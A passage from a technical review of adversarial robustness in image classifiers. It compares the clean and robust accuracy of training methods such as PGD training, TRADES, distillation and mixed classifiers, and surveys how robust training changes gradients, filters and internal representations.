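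It measured distances only between images in the datasets, and other possible images of the two classes may be closer together. When Bartoldson and colleagues had people label attacked CIFAR-10 images, most of them gave about 280 of the 10,000 the same wrong label as the network did. For those images, a plausible picture of another class lay within 8/255. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe may therefore be real for a few percent of CIFAR-10, but that is probably too few images to explain most of the lost accuracy.

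### A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn

The distance-based classifier requires every possible image of every class, but the training set has only 50,000 examples. A new picture of a dog may well be closer to a training picture of a cat than to any training picture of a dog. We therefore can't tell from the existence proof how many examples a learner needs.

A model by Schmidt and colleagues, which Wang, Ye and colleagues use in their own proof, makes the difference easy to calculate. In a simple version, each input has 10,000 values and the attack budget is 0.5. Value i equals y·θ_i plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, where θ_i is +1 or −1 and the learner does not know which. A linear classifier with the true θ as its weights gets almost every input right, attacked or not, so the two goals do not conflict.

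A learner can estimate θ by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results:

- With one example, clean accuracy is already about 99.99%, but robust accuracy is close to zero.
- With ten examples, clean accuracy is practically 100% and robust accuracy is about 99.5%.

The difference comes from errors in the weights. On a clean input, most of these errors cancel, and the score averages 10,000 in the right direction. An attacker lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, where the errors accumulate. With one example, that sum is about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by over 20,000 and reverses the answer. With ten examples, the sum falls to about 15,100, and the attack lowers the score by only about 7,500, which is too little to reverse the average score.

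Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that extra examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning in this model. The examples don't need labels, and their number only has to be proportional to the square root of the number of values in each input.

More general results also indicate that robust learning is harder. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) describes two. The first is that allowing attacks never lowers Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels and is a standard guide to how much data learning requires. The second is that there is a set of classifiers for which every "proper" learning rule, meaning one that must choose from that set, generalises poorly under attack, while a rule that may choose from outside the set can succeed. Failure can therefore come from the form of the model as well as from a shortage of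 data.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also locates the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, more training images narrow the gap in clean accuracy without lowering robustness, as expected if a shortage of data is the main problem. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million generated images has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, and another trained on 10 million has 93.69% and 63.89%. The ordinary network with the same architecture has 94.78% clean accuracy, so the gap has shrunk from between seven and ten points to 2.3 points for the first network and 1.1 for the second.

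The ordinary network did not train on generated images, so the comparison slightly favours the robust ones. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* also mentions experiments in which adding data to adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. Still, the leaderboard results make it unlikely that CIFAR-10 itself imposes a gap of seven points or more.

### The gap across 186 published networks

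Papers on robust training usually report the clean accuracy of their own networks but not that of a comparable ordinary network. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected clean accuracies of ordinary networks to compare with all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary network shows its total distance from the state of the art, while comparing it with an ordinary network of the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

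| Leaderboard | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 networks) |

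Robust training reduces clean accuracy most on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 spread over ten times as many classes. The reduction is smallest for the ℓ2 budget, which Bunzel considers a weaker threat.

About half of the architecture matches are approximate. For 94 networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network with the same architecture and used a related architecture instead. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. Using only exact matches hardly changes the CIFAR-10 figures but reduces the average CIFAR-100 gap by 3.5 points, though that average then covers only ten networks.

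Even when the architectures match exactly, the training recipes can differ, because the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections. Bunzel uses 96.0% as the ordinary accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench's own ordinary network of that architecture has 94.78%. That 1.2-point difference could be half the measured gap for a strong robust network. On ImageNet, the ordinary accuracies come from older training recipes although newer ones exist, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

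The averages also include four networks, out of the 98 on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, that have almost no robustness (less than 1.5% accuracy under AutoAttack). All four have about 89% clean accuracy or more, so including them makes the average loss of clean accuracy from robust training look slightly smaller.

The largest gap on that list is 54.77 points. Bunzel takes this as a sign that some robust models give up more clean accuracy than they retain in robust accuracy. The gap comes from one small certified CROWN-IBP network from 2020, which has 44.73% clean accuracy. It is measured against the best ordinary network, which has 99.50%, rather than one of similar size. Among the 96 networks with an architecture match, the largest gap is 15.76 points.

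Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict the tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 network, although the average in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for CIFAR-100, although the average in the tables is 66.61%. The tables agree with RobustBench on CIFAR-10.

### The routes at equal architecture, data and budget

VanillaBench doesn't separate the training routes. A fair comparison between them needs the same architecture, training images and perturbation budget, and preferably the same researchers. The robust networks in each row of the next table meet these conditions. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

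| Setting | Ordinary | PGD training | TRADES | Gradient penalty | Distillation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 93.02% / – | 82.50% / 48.04% | 82.78% / 47.63% | – | 82.98% / 51.49% | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 72.92% / – | 57.52% / 24.68% | 56.32% / 22.69% | – | 56.55% / 28.00% | – |
| ImageNet, Swin-B, 4/255 | 84.19% / 0.00% | 77.20% / 56.12% | – | 77.78% / 51.58% | – | – |
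| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network, 8/255 | – | 78.16% / 41.62% | – | – | – | 55.18% / 36.80% |

The robust accuracies in the first two rows are from Li and colleagues, with RSLAD as the distillation method. The ordinary accuracies in those rows are Bunzel's reference values, and the CIFAR-100 value is for the closely related PreActResNet-18. The ImageNet row is from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, and the last row is from De Palma, whose certified method, CC-Dist, also uses a teacher.

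A dash marks a missing matched result. The table therefore doesn't show how gradient penalties rank against TRADES, distillation or certified training, and it compares certified training only with PGD training. The curvature penalty CURE also used a ResNet-18, but filling the first gap with its result would be unfair because that network dates from 2019 and was trained with a different recipe.

On CIFAR-10, PGD training, TRADES and distillation each lose about ten points of clean accuracy. Distillation therefore gets 3.5 points more robust accuracy than PGD training for a similar loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gains 3.3 points of robust accuracy and loses one point of clean accuracy.

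Differences in clean accuracy between these methods are less reliable than they appear in the table. For TRADES with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report 82.78%, Waseda and colleagues 81.25%, and Wang, Ye and colleagues 79.67%. This three-point range is wider than any difference between the three robust methods in the first row.

Certified training gives up by far the most clean accuracy. The certified network's clean accuracy is 23 points lower than the PGD-trained network's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is about five points lower. In return, its robustness is proven for about 35% of the test images.

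The gradient penalty can be compared with a simple mixture that sends each image at random to one of two networks, the PGD-trained Swin-B with a probability of 92% or the ordinary one with a probability of 8%. The mixture's expected clean accuracy is 77.76%, and its expected robust accuracy at the full budget is at least 51.63%. The penalised network's figures are almost identical, so at that budget it balances clean and robust accuracy no better than the mixture, though it takes less time to train. At 2/255 it does better, with 66.20% robust accuracy compared with the mixture's 61.99%.

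Whether robustness is worth the lost clean accuracy depends on how common attacks are. If all errors are equally harmful, the distilled ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is better than an ordinary one only when attackers alter more than about 16% of the inputs, because it makes more errors below that rate.

Some of the loss in clean accuracy appears to bring no gain in robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that using weaker perturbations on borderline training images hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy.

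### An ordinary network as the teacher

An ordinarily trained network is more accurate on clean images than a robust one, so it can guide robust training. LBGAT (learnable boundary guided adversarial training) trains a robust network to make predictions on attacked images similar to those an ordinary network makes on the clean versions. ARREST, which Suzuki and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a network on attacked images while keeping its internal representations close to those of an ordinary network.

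In the distillation experiments described earlier, students trained on clean images gained no robustness from ordinary teachers. LBGAT and ARREST avoid this problem by training the student on attacked images, which make it robust, so the teacher only has to supply accurate targets.

Waseda and colleagues compared both methods with TRADES and with AR-AT, their own repaired invariance penalty, which uses no teacher. The ARREST figures are copied from its paper. Cells again give clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

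| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% / 48.54% | 84.33% / 51.75% | 54.74% / 23.60% | 57.61% / 26.88% |
| LBGAT | 85.00% / 48.85% | 88.19% / 52.56% | 65.87% / 23.19% | 68.17% / 26.92% |
| ARREST | 86.63% / 46.14% | 90.24% / 50.20% | – | 73.05% / 24.32% |
| AR-AT | 87.82% / 49.02% | 90.89% / 50.77% | 67.51% / 23.38% | 72.51% / 24.18% |
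| AR-AT, averaged weights | 86.44% / 50.28% | 90.06% / 54.03% | 67.17% / 24.36% | 72.37% / 27.31% |

LBGAT raises clean accuracy over TRADES by almost four points on CIFAR-10, with no loss of robustness, and by about eleven points on CIFAR-100, with nearly the same robustness. ARREST raises clean accuracy further but loses some robust accuracy. These gains are large compared with the differences between PGD training, TRADES and MART, and they suggest that much of the usual loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is avoidable.

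Waseda and colleagues argue that the benefit comes partly from using separate teacher and student networks, which avoids both problems they found in TRADES. The student's errors on attacked images can't degrade the teacher's targets, and clean and attacked images don't share batch normalisation.

They tested this explanation by varying how many layers the clean and attacked branches shared. The unrepaired penalty did poorly when the branches shared weights and better when they were fully separate. AR-AT worked well even with shared weights, because it stops the harmful gradient and keeps separate normalisation layers. It also adds a small predictor network that maps attacked representations to clean ones, and it applies the penalty to several late layers.

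In AR-AT, the normalisation layers control much of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The method trains one set of these layers on clean images and another on attacked images, and normally uses the second set to classify every test image. A ResNet-18 used this way had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Switching to the layers for clean images, with all other weights unchanged, raised clean accuracy to 92.84% but reduced accuracy under PGD to 1.98%.

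An ordinary teacher doesn't always help. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, LBGAT had 80.80% clean and 50.42% robust accuracy, both lower than plain adversarial training (84.58% and 52.25%). Waseda and colleagues had to lower LBGAT's learning rate because the gradients exploded, so poor tuning may partly explain the result. AR-AT reached 88.66% clean and 59.28% robust accuracy.

### One accurate teacher and one robust teacher

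A student can also learn from both kinds of teacher at once. B-MTARD (balanced multi-teacher adversarial robustness distillation) uses the loss

w₁·CE(f(x), t_c(x)) + w₂·CE(f(x′), t_r(x′))

where t_c is the ordinary teacher and t_r the robust one, and the cross-entropy uses their soft labels as targets. The student learns clean images from one teacher and attacked images from the other.

Without balancing, one teacher could dominate. B-MTARD adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ during training so that the student learns from both teachers at a similar speed. It also adjusts each teacher's temperature. If a teacher's predictions have higher entropy than the student's on the same images, its temperature falls by 0.001, which sharpens the predictions. If they have lower entropy, the temperature rises by the same amount.

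Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, start from a method with a robust teacher only, IBD. It matches the student's internal features to the teacher's, with learned weights that decide which layers to compare. Their "double distillation" takes the soft labels for clean images from an ordinary teacher. "Joint distillation" also matches that teacher's internal features. Both give the attacked images a weight of 0.9 and the clean ones 0.1. These are the results for a PreActResNet-18 student:

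| Method | Teachers | CIFAR-10: clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | none | 83.40% / 47.76% | 56.21% / 25.48% |
| RSLAD | robust | 83.40% / 51.49% | 58.05% / 28.39% |
| IBD | robust | 83.62% / 51.78% | 58.28% / 29.04% |
| Double distillation | both | 84.08% / 51.69% | 59.09% / 28.26% |
| Joint distillation | both | 84.02% / 51.89% | 59.45% / 28.79% |
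| B-MTARD | both | 89.52% / 45.12% | 65.25% / 23.06% |

Adding the ordinary teacher to IBD gains at most half a point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about one point on CIFAR-100, and makes training take about 1.5 times as long. B-MTARD gains six to seven points of clean accuracy but loses about as much robust accuracy, which leaves it less robust than plain PGD training. It still offers a better balance than choosing at random between two networks. Choosing at random between the joint-distillation student and an ordinary ResNet-18, in proportions that match B-MTARD's 45.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, would give only about 85% clean accuracy.

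Which method looks best depends on how one combines clean and robust accuracy. Adding them puts B-MTARD 3.5 points ahead of PGD training on CIFAR-10. The harmonic mean, which Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues use, penalises an imbalance and puts B-MTARD 0.7 points behind. Bunzel does not combine the two accuracies, arguing that any single score hides information.

The harmonic mean also gives only weak support for the second teacher. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues report 64.16 for joint distillation and 63.96 for IBD on CIFAR-10, but an IBD run in their appendix with slightly more weight on clean images scores 64.19. A small change in one setting therefore raised the score as much as the second teacher did. The second teacher's benefit also depends on the student's size. With one million weights, the joint-distillation student was 0.7 points less robust than the IBD student. With 21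 million, it had 1.2 points more clean accuracy and almost the same robustness.

Adding B-MTARD's balancing to joint distillation raised clean accuracy to 86.77% and lowered robust accuracy to 47.14%, so the balancing seems to account for a good part of B-MTARD's bias toward clean accuracy.

### Preserving the embeddings of a pretrained model

The same idea applies to models that don't classify images into a fixed list of classes. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to produce vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. It can classify a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of written class descriptions. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes how systems such as LLaVA connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model. A robust replacement for the encoder is most useful if the rest of such a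 system can still use its embeddings.

FARE fine-tunes the image encoder φ to keep the original embeddings under attack. For each image, its loss is

max ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

where φ₀ is the original encoder with fixed weights and the maximum is over all attacked inputs within the budget. FARE is a form of distillation from an ordinary teacher in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher. It needs no labels or class descriptions, so the result isn't tied to one task.

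The clean image is itself one of the allowed inputs, which means that the loss also limits how far the clean embeddings can drift. Suppose that class descriptions have embeddings of length 1 and that the score for a class is its inner product with the image embedding. If the new embedding is within a distance D of the original, each score changes by at most D, and the gap between two scores by at most 2D. An image whose correct class originally led by 0.1 therefore keeps its label under any attack for which D is below 0.05. (The calculation leaves out CLIP's rescaling of image embeddings to a common length.)

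The original encoder also limits what FARE can achieve. If two images are close enough for their perturbation budgets to overlap, some input is an allowed attack on both. If their original embeddings are 0.4 apart, for example, the new embedding of that shared input must be at least 0.2 away from one of them. Training cannot remove this error, so FARE may still have to compromise when the original encoder gives similar images very different embeddings.

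### Mixing two classifiers

The robust entries with the highest clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard combine two already trained networks. MixedNUTS pairs an ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 and needs no further training. RobustBench lists it with 95.19% clean accuracy and a best known robust accuracy of 69.71%, measured with an attack adapted to the mixture.

In its simplest form, a mixed classifier averages the two networks' probabilities, with a weight α on the robust one. Let m be the robust network's margin on an attacked image, meaning its probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for a wrong one. At worst, the attacker makes the ordinary network put all its probability on that wrong class. The mixture still gives the right answer if

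α·m > 1 − α

If the robust network has weight α = 0.6 in the mixture, the mixture withstands any failure of the ordinary network when the robust network's probability for the correct class is more than 0.667 above its probability for any wrong class. Probabilities of 0.90 for the correct class and 0.05 for a wrong one meet this condition, but with 0.5 and 0.3 an attacker can change the answer.

On clean images, the ordinary network can correct the robust network's mistakes. Suppose the robust network assigns probability 0.3 to the correct class and 0.5 to a wrong one, while the ordinary network assigns them 0.98 and 0.01. The mixed probabilities are 0.572 for the correct class and 0.304 for the wrong one.

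Mixing therefore works well if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS applies a nonlinear function to the robust network's logits before averaging to increase this difference in confidence.

Its robust component is probably the network that Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images, since the architecture and the number of images match. That network has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on its own. If so, mixing removed more than a quarter of its clean errors and lowered its robust accuracy by only one point. An earlier entry that uses an additional network to control the mixing has slightly higher clean accuracy, 95.23%, but lower robust accuracy, 68.06%. (Bunzel gives the smallest CIFAR-10 gap, 4.27 points, to MixedNUTS, but it matches the clean accuracy of this earlier entry.)

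The top network on the leaderboard has 1.5 points less clean accuracy than MixedNUTS but four points more robust accuracy. MixedNUTS also has to run two large networks on every image. Distilling the mixture into a single network might avoid this, but the student would need to reproduce the ordinary network's corrections without becoming as fragile as that network.

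## What robust training changes inside the network

Two networks can have the same clean and robust accuracy but process inputs differently. Researchers have looked for such differences in input gradients, learned filters, hidden-layer activations and the features those activations represent. Most of this work compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, so it is better evidence of how robust networks differ internally from ordinary ones than of how the three training methods differ from each other.

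### Input gradients

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared pairs of public ImageNet networks with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. For 10,000 validation images, they summed the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The last two columns of the table divide the images by whether ten-step PGD failed or succeeded against the adversarially trained network.

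| Architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.82 | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.42 | 10.96 | 75.90 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.73 | 7.08 | 75.64 |

The first-order effect of an ℓ∞ attack is proportional to this sum, so adversarial training reduces that effect by a factor of 53 to 104. Within each robust network, the gradient is seven to eleven times smaller on images that the network still classifies correctly under attack than on those it misclassifies.

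A small gradient on a single image does not prove that the network is robust there, as the ordinary ResNet-50 shows. About 25 of the 10,000 images survived ten-step PGD, but AutoAttack broke all of them. Their average gradient norm was only 0.030, far below the average for any of the robust networks. The gradient probably vanished because the network was so confident about these images, an effect called gradient masking.

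The gradient of the loss also depends on whether the network is right. In the linear example, it equals the probability of the wrong class times the weights. Its norm is therefore 0.289 × 3.5 = 1.01 if the correct label is +1 and 0.711 × 3.5 = 2.49 if the correct label is −1, although the score is equally sensitive to the input in both cases. This difference may explain why the gradient norms of the adversarially trained Swin-B form two clusters, with most misclassified clean images in the cluster of large norms.

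The Swin-B that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty does not have these two clusters. Many of its misclassified images have small gradients too, probably because the penalty applies to every training image, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

In other respects the two robust networks look very similar. For each image, the team correlated the logarithm of the gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the edge strength there. They did this for both the loss gradient and a saliency map, which records the largest absolute derivative of the correct class's logit across the three colour channels.

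| Training of Swin-B | AutoAttack accuracy | Loss gradient and edges | Saliency map and edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 51.58% | +0.57 | +0.56 |
| PGD | 56.16% | +0.57 | +0.56 |
| Alignment with edges | 35.02% | +0.39 | +0.61 |

The correlation separates robust networks from ordinary ones but does not rank the robust ones by how robust they are. The penalised and PGD-trained networks have the same correlations to two decimal places, although their robust accuracies differ by more than four points. The network trained to align its gradients with edges has the highest correlation for the saliency map and the lowest accuracy of the three.

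One unexplained difference is that the PGD-trained network's gradients contain more values extremely close to zero than the penalised network's. Nearly all of the excess is in the green channel. Camera sensors sample green differently from red and blue, which might be the cause, but testing this would require unprocessed ImageNet photographs. Doubling the penalty on the green channel lowered both clean and robust accuracy by about 0.3 points.

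### Convolution filters

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. For *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 71 robust networks from RobustBench, covering 13 architectures and three datasets. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network of each architecture, but used pretrained ones for ImageNet. The two groups of networks gave them a very large collection of 3 × 3 filters.

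One study compared the 3 × 3 filters of ordinary and robust networks. It discarded filters whose weights were all close to zero, scaled the rest to the same maximum weight, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between filters. A single pattern accounted for 67% of the variation in ordinary networks but only 39% in robust ones, so robust networks have more varied filters. They also have fewer filters close to zero.

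On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the filters differ most in the first convolutional layer and in the last fifth of the network. In the first layer of almost all the robust networks, many filters compute a weighted sum of a single pixel's colour channels. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, combined with ReLU, act as thresholds.

Suppose a unit averages the three colour values of a pixel, subtracts 0.3 and applies a ReLU. If the average is 0.2, an attack of 8/255 can raise it to at most 0.231, so the output stays at zero. If the average is 0.5, the unit passes the perturbation on unchanged. Such thresholds can therefore protect only some regions of an image. In one robust WideResNet-34-10, different filters removed the perturbation from different regions, such as a cat or the background behind it. Mądry and colleagues had found similar thresholds in their MNIST network.

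In the deepest layers, many of the ordinary networks' filters resemble one another and look like simple blurs, whereas those of robust networks are more varied. One likely reason is that large networks have more capacity than ordinary CIFAR classification needs, so many filters are redundant or unused, while robust classification uses more of them. The ImageNet results fit this explanation. The ImageNet networks have fewer 3 × 3 filters than the CIFAR networks (about 2 million on average, compared with 9 million) and must solve a harder task. Their filters hardly differ between robust and ordinary training, with a measured divergence of 0.01, compared with 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.55 on CIFAR-10. However, the ImageNet networks are also less robust than the CIFAR-10 ones, which could also reduce the difference.

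Extra data may explain part of the difference on CIFAR, because many of the robust networks, unlike the ordinary ones, were trained on additional images. The leaderboard also mixes training methods, and Gavrikov and Keuper pool all the robust networks, so their results cannot show whether distillation or a gradient penalty produces the same filters as PGD training.

### Comparing hidden layers

Two layers can have different numbers of neurons, and even layers of the same size need not use corresponding neurons for the same purpose. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing which images each layer treats as similar. It works in three steps:

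1. Give the same n images to both layers, and subtract each neuron's average activation.
2. For each layer, compute the inner product between the activations for every pair of images. This gives two n × n tables, K and L.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the tables, treating each as one long list of numbers.

CKA is 1 if the two layers differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if their tables are unrelated. For layers with one neuron each, it is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations. If three images produce the activations (−1, 0, 1) in one layer and (−2, 0, 2) in another, CKA is 1. If the second layer instead produces (−1, −1, 2), CKA is 0.75.

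Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, used CKA to compare activations on clean and attacked CIFAR images. The activations differed markedly in ordinary networks but were very similar in adversarially trained ones. This held for networks trained with labels and for those trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to produce similar activations for altered copies of the same image and different activations for other images. Greater similarity was associated with greater robustness, especially in layers near the end of the network.

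Much of this follows from the aim of the training. A network that gives an attacked image the same label as the clean one must produce similar outputs for both, and its last hidden layers feed directly into those outputs. However, high similarity does not guarantee high robustness. The invariance penalty that Waseda and colleagues started from made clean and attacked representations more alike than TRADES did, yet the resulting network was less robust.

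Ghofrani and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training makes representations converge towards a universal set of features. That claim is about similarity between networks, so similarity in how one network represents clean and attacked images is weak evidence for it.

In *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022) made several small changes to individual images, such as slight rotations, blurs and shifts in brightness, and followed the resulting directions through the layers. At each layer they computed the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Three directions with singular values of 3, 3 and 3 have a stable rank of 3. If the singular values are 3, 0.3 and 0.3, the stable rank is 1.02, because the layer has almost merged the directions into one.

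In an ordinary ResNet-50, random noise directions merge quickly, while natural changes mostly stay distinct until the final classification layer. Kvinge and colleagues report that adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget makes a network preserve noise directions more and natural ones less. This is compatible with the small gradients of robust networks because preservation is measured by stable rank, which does not depend on overall size. A layer that shrinks every noise direction by a factor of 100 leaves their stable rank unchanged. The loss of natural directions may help explain the lower clean accuracy of robust networks, since networks that preserved those directions also tended to be more accurate.

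### Shared invariances

CKA can also give a misleading picture of how similar two networks are. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, point out that it compares activations on a fixed set of images without testing which changes to those images each network ignores. They propose a measure called STIR, which does test this:

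1. Choose a reference network and a set of images.
2. For each image, start from random pixels and adjust them until the reference network's activations nearly match those for the image.
3. Give the original images and the constructed ones to a second network, and compute the CKA between its two sets of activations.

If the result is close to 1, the second network also treats the constructed images like the originals, so it shares the reference network's invariances. The result can depend on which network is the reference. For example, a network with a constant output ignores every change to its input, so it shares all the invariances of a network whose output varies, but the varying network does not share all the invariances of the constant one.

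Nanda and colleagues applied both measures to pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Adversarial training used an ℓ2 budget of 1.0.

| Reference network | Second network | CKA | STIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.967 | 0.56–0.61 |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 0.536 | 0.509 |
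| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 0.536 | 0.405 |

The two ordinary networks are slightly more alike than the two robust ones when measured by CKA. STIR gives the opposite result by a wide margin, and the networks' predictions support it. The two robust networks predicted the same class for about 90% of the constructed images, while the two ordinary ones agreed on only 35% to 52%.

Adversarial training also made different architectures more alike. Two ResNets and two VGG networks (an older design without skip connections) had high STIR values with one another after adversarial training. After ordinary training, high values appeared mainly between the ResNets. CKA was high for all pairs with the same kind of training, so CKA alone would not have revealed this difference.

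The similarity does not extend to the worst case. Nanda and colleagues also constructed images whose representations matched those of the originals in the reference network but differed as much as possible in the second. STIR then fell below 0.1, even for two adversarially trained networks. An attacker can therefore still find changes to an image that affect one robust network's representations but not another's.

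The same study compared adversarial training, TRADES and MART on a ResNet-18. The networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but STIR between different methods was about 0.5, much lower than between two runs of adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the methods achieve robustness in very different ways.

That conclusion is firmer for MART than for TRADES. One figure caption describes TRADES and adversarial training as an exception, which suggests that they do share many invariances. The paper also gives β as 0.1 in the main text but 1.0 in the appendix. Both are far below the usual value of about 6, so the penalties had less effect than in most published networks. With a VGG-16, STIR between the methods was much higher, though still lower between adversarial training and MART. The experiment still shows that networks with similar accuracies can have different invariances.

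### Robust and non-robust features

Robust networks may resemble one another because they can rely on fewer patterns. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues divided features, the patterns that help predict the label, into robust and non-robust ones. Robust features still help when an attacker can change the input, whereas non-robust features help on clean inputs but become useless or even misleading under attack.

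The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues used to prove an unavoidable trade-off combines one strong, robust feature with many weak, non-robust ones.

An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues indicates that real images also contain non-robust features. They attacked each training image so that a network predicted a wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat would be labelled "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) recounts that a network trained on these images learned to classify clean images correctly, even though the labels look wrong to a person. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that occur in real images of the wrong class.

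This account describes patterns in the data but does not explain how a network represents them internally, or why an attack can affect so many of them at once.

### Five features in two neurons

A hidden layer can represent a feature as a direction in its activation space. That space has only as many perpendicular directions as the layer has neurons, but the layer can represent more features than that if their directions aren't all perpendicular, which is called superposition.

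Suppose that a layer has two neurons and needs to represent five features. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and read off each feature's strength as the inner product of the activations with its direction. If the features have strengths a₁ to a₅, the reading for feature 1 is

a₁ + 0.309·(a₂ + a₅) − 0.809·(a₃ + a₄)

The terms after a₁ are interference. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A small negative bias followed by a ReLU removes all but the first. The arrangement works well as long as few features are active at once.

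An attacker can fool the network by changing several features at once. Lowering feature 1 to 0.72 and raising features 2 and 3 to 0.28 gives a reading of 0.580 for feature 1 and 0.589 for feature 2. The network would then choose feature 2, although feature 1 is still more than twice as strong as any other. If every feature had its own neuron, the attacker would have to change the strengths by 0.5 instead of 0.28.

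In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether real attacks exploit interference in this way. They trained small networks to identify the class with the most evidence in the input, but forced all the information through a layer with fewer neurons than classes. In these networks, the directions of the features determine the best ℓ2 perturbation, and PGD found almost exactly that one. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two neurons and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 neurons, compared with about zero for random perturbations.

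Similar feature arrangements also explained why attacks transfer from one network to another. The share of attacks that worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements became more alike.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The linear example, for instance, has only one score and no hidden features that could interfere, but a large enough attack still changes its label.

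### Toy models of robust training

If interference makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training might work by reducing it. Gorton and Lewis tested this first in a toy model, where they could measure superposition directly. The model compresses 100 features into 20 neurons and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the model represents. Each represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons, 20, gives the number of features per neuron. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They then attacked the models with ℓ2 perturbations of 10% of the average input length, chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

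Training the models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with the data otherwise unchanged, reduced both their vulnerability and the number of features per neuron. In the pair of models examined in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

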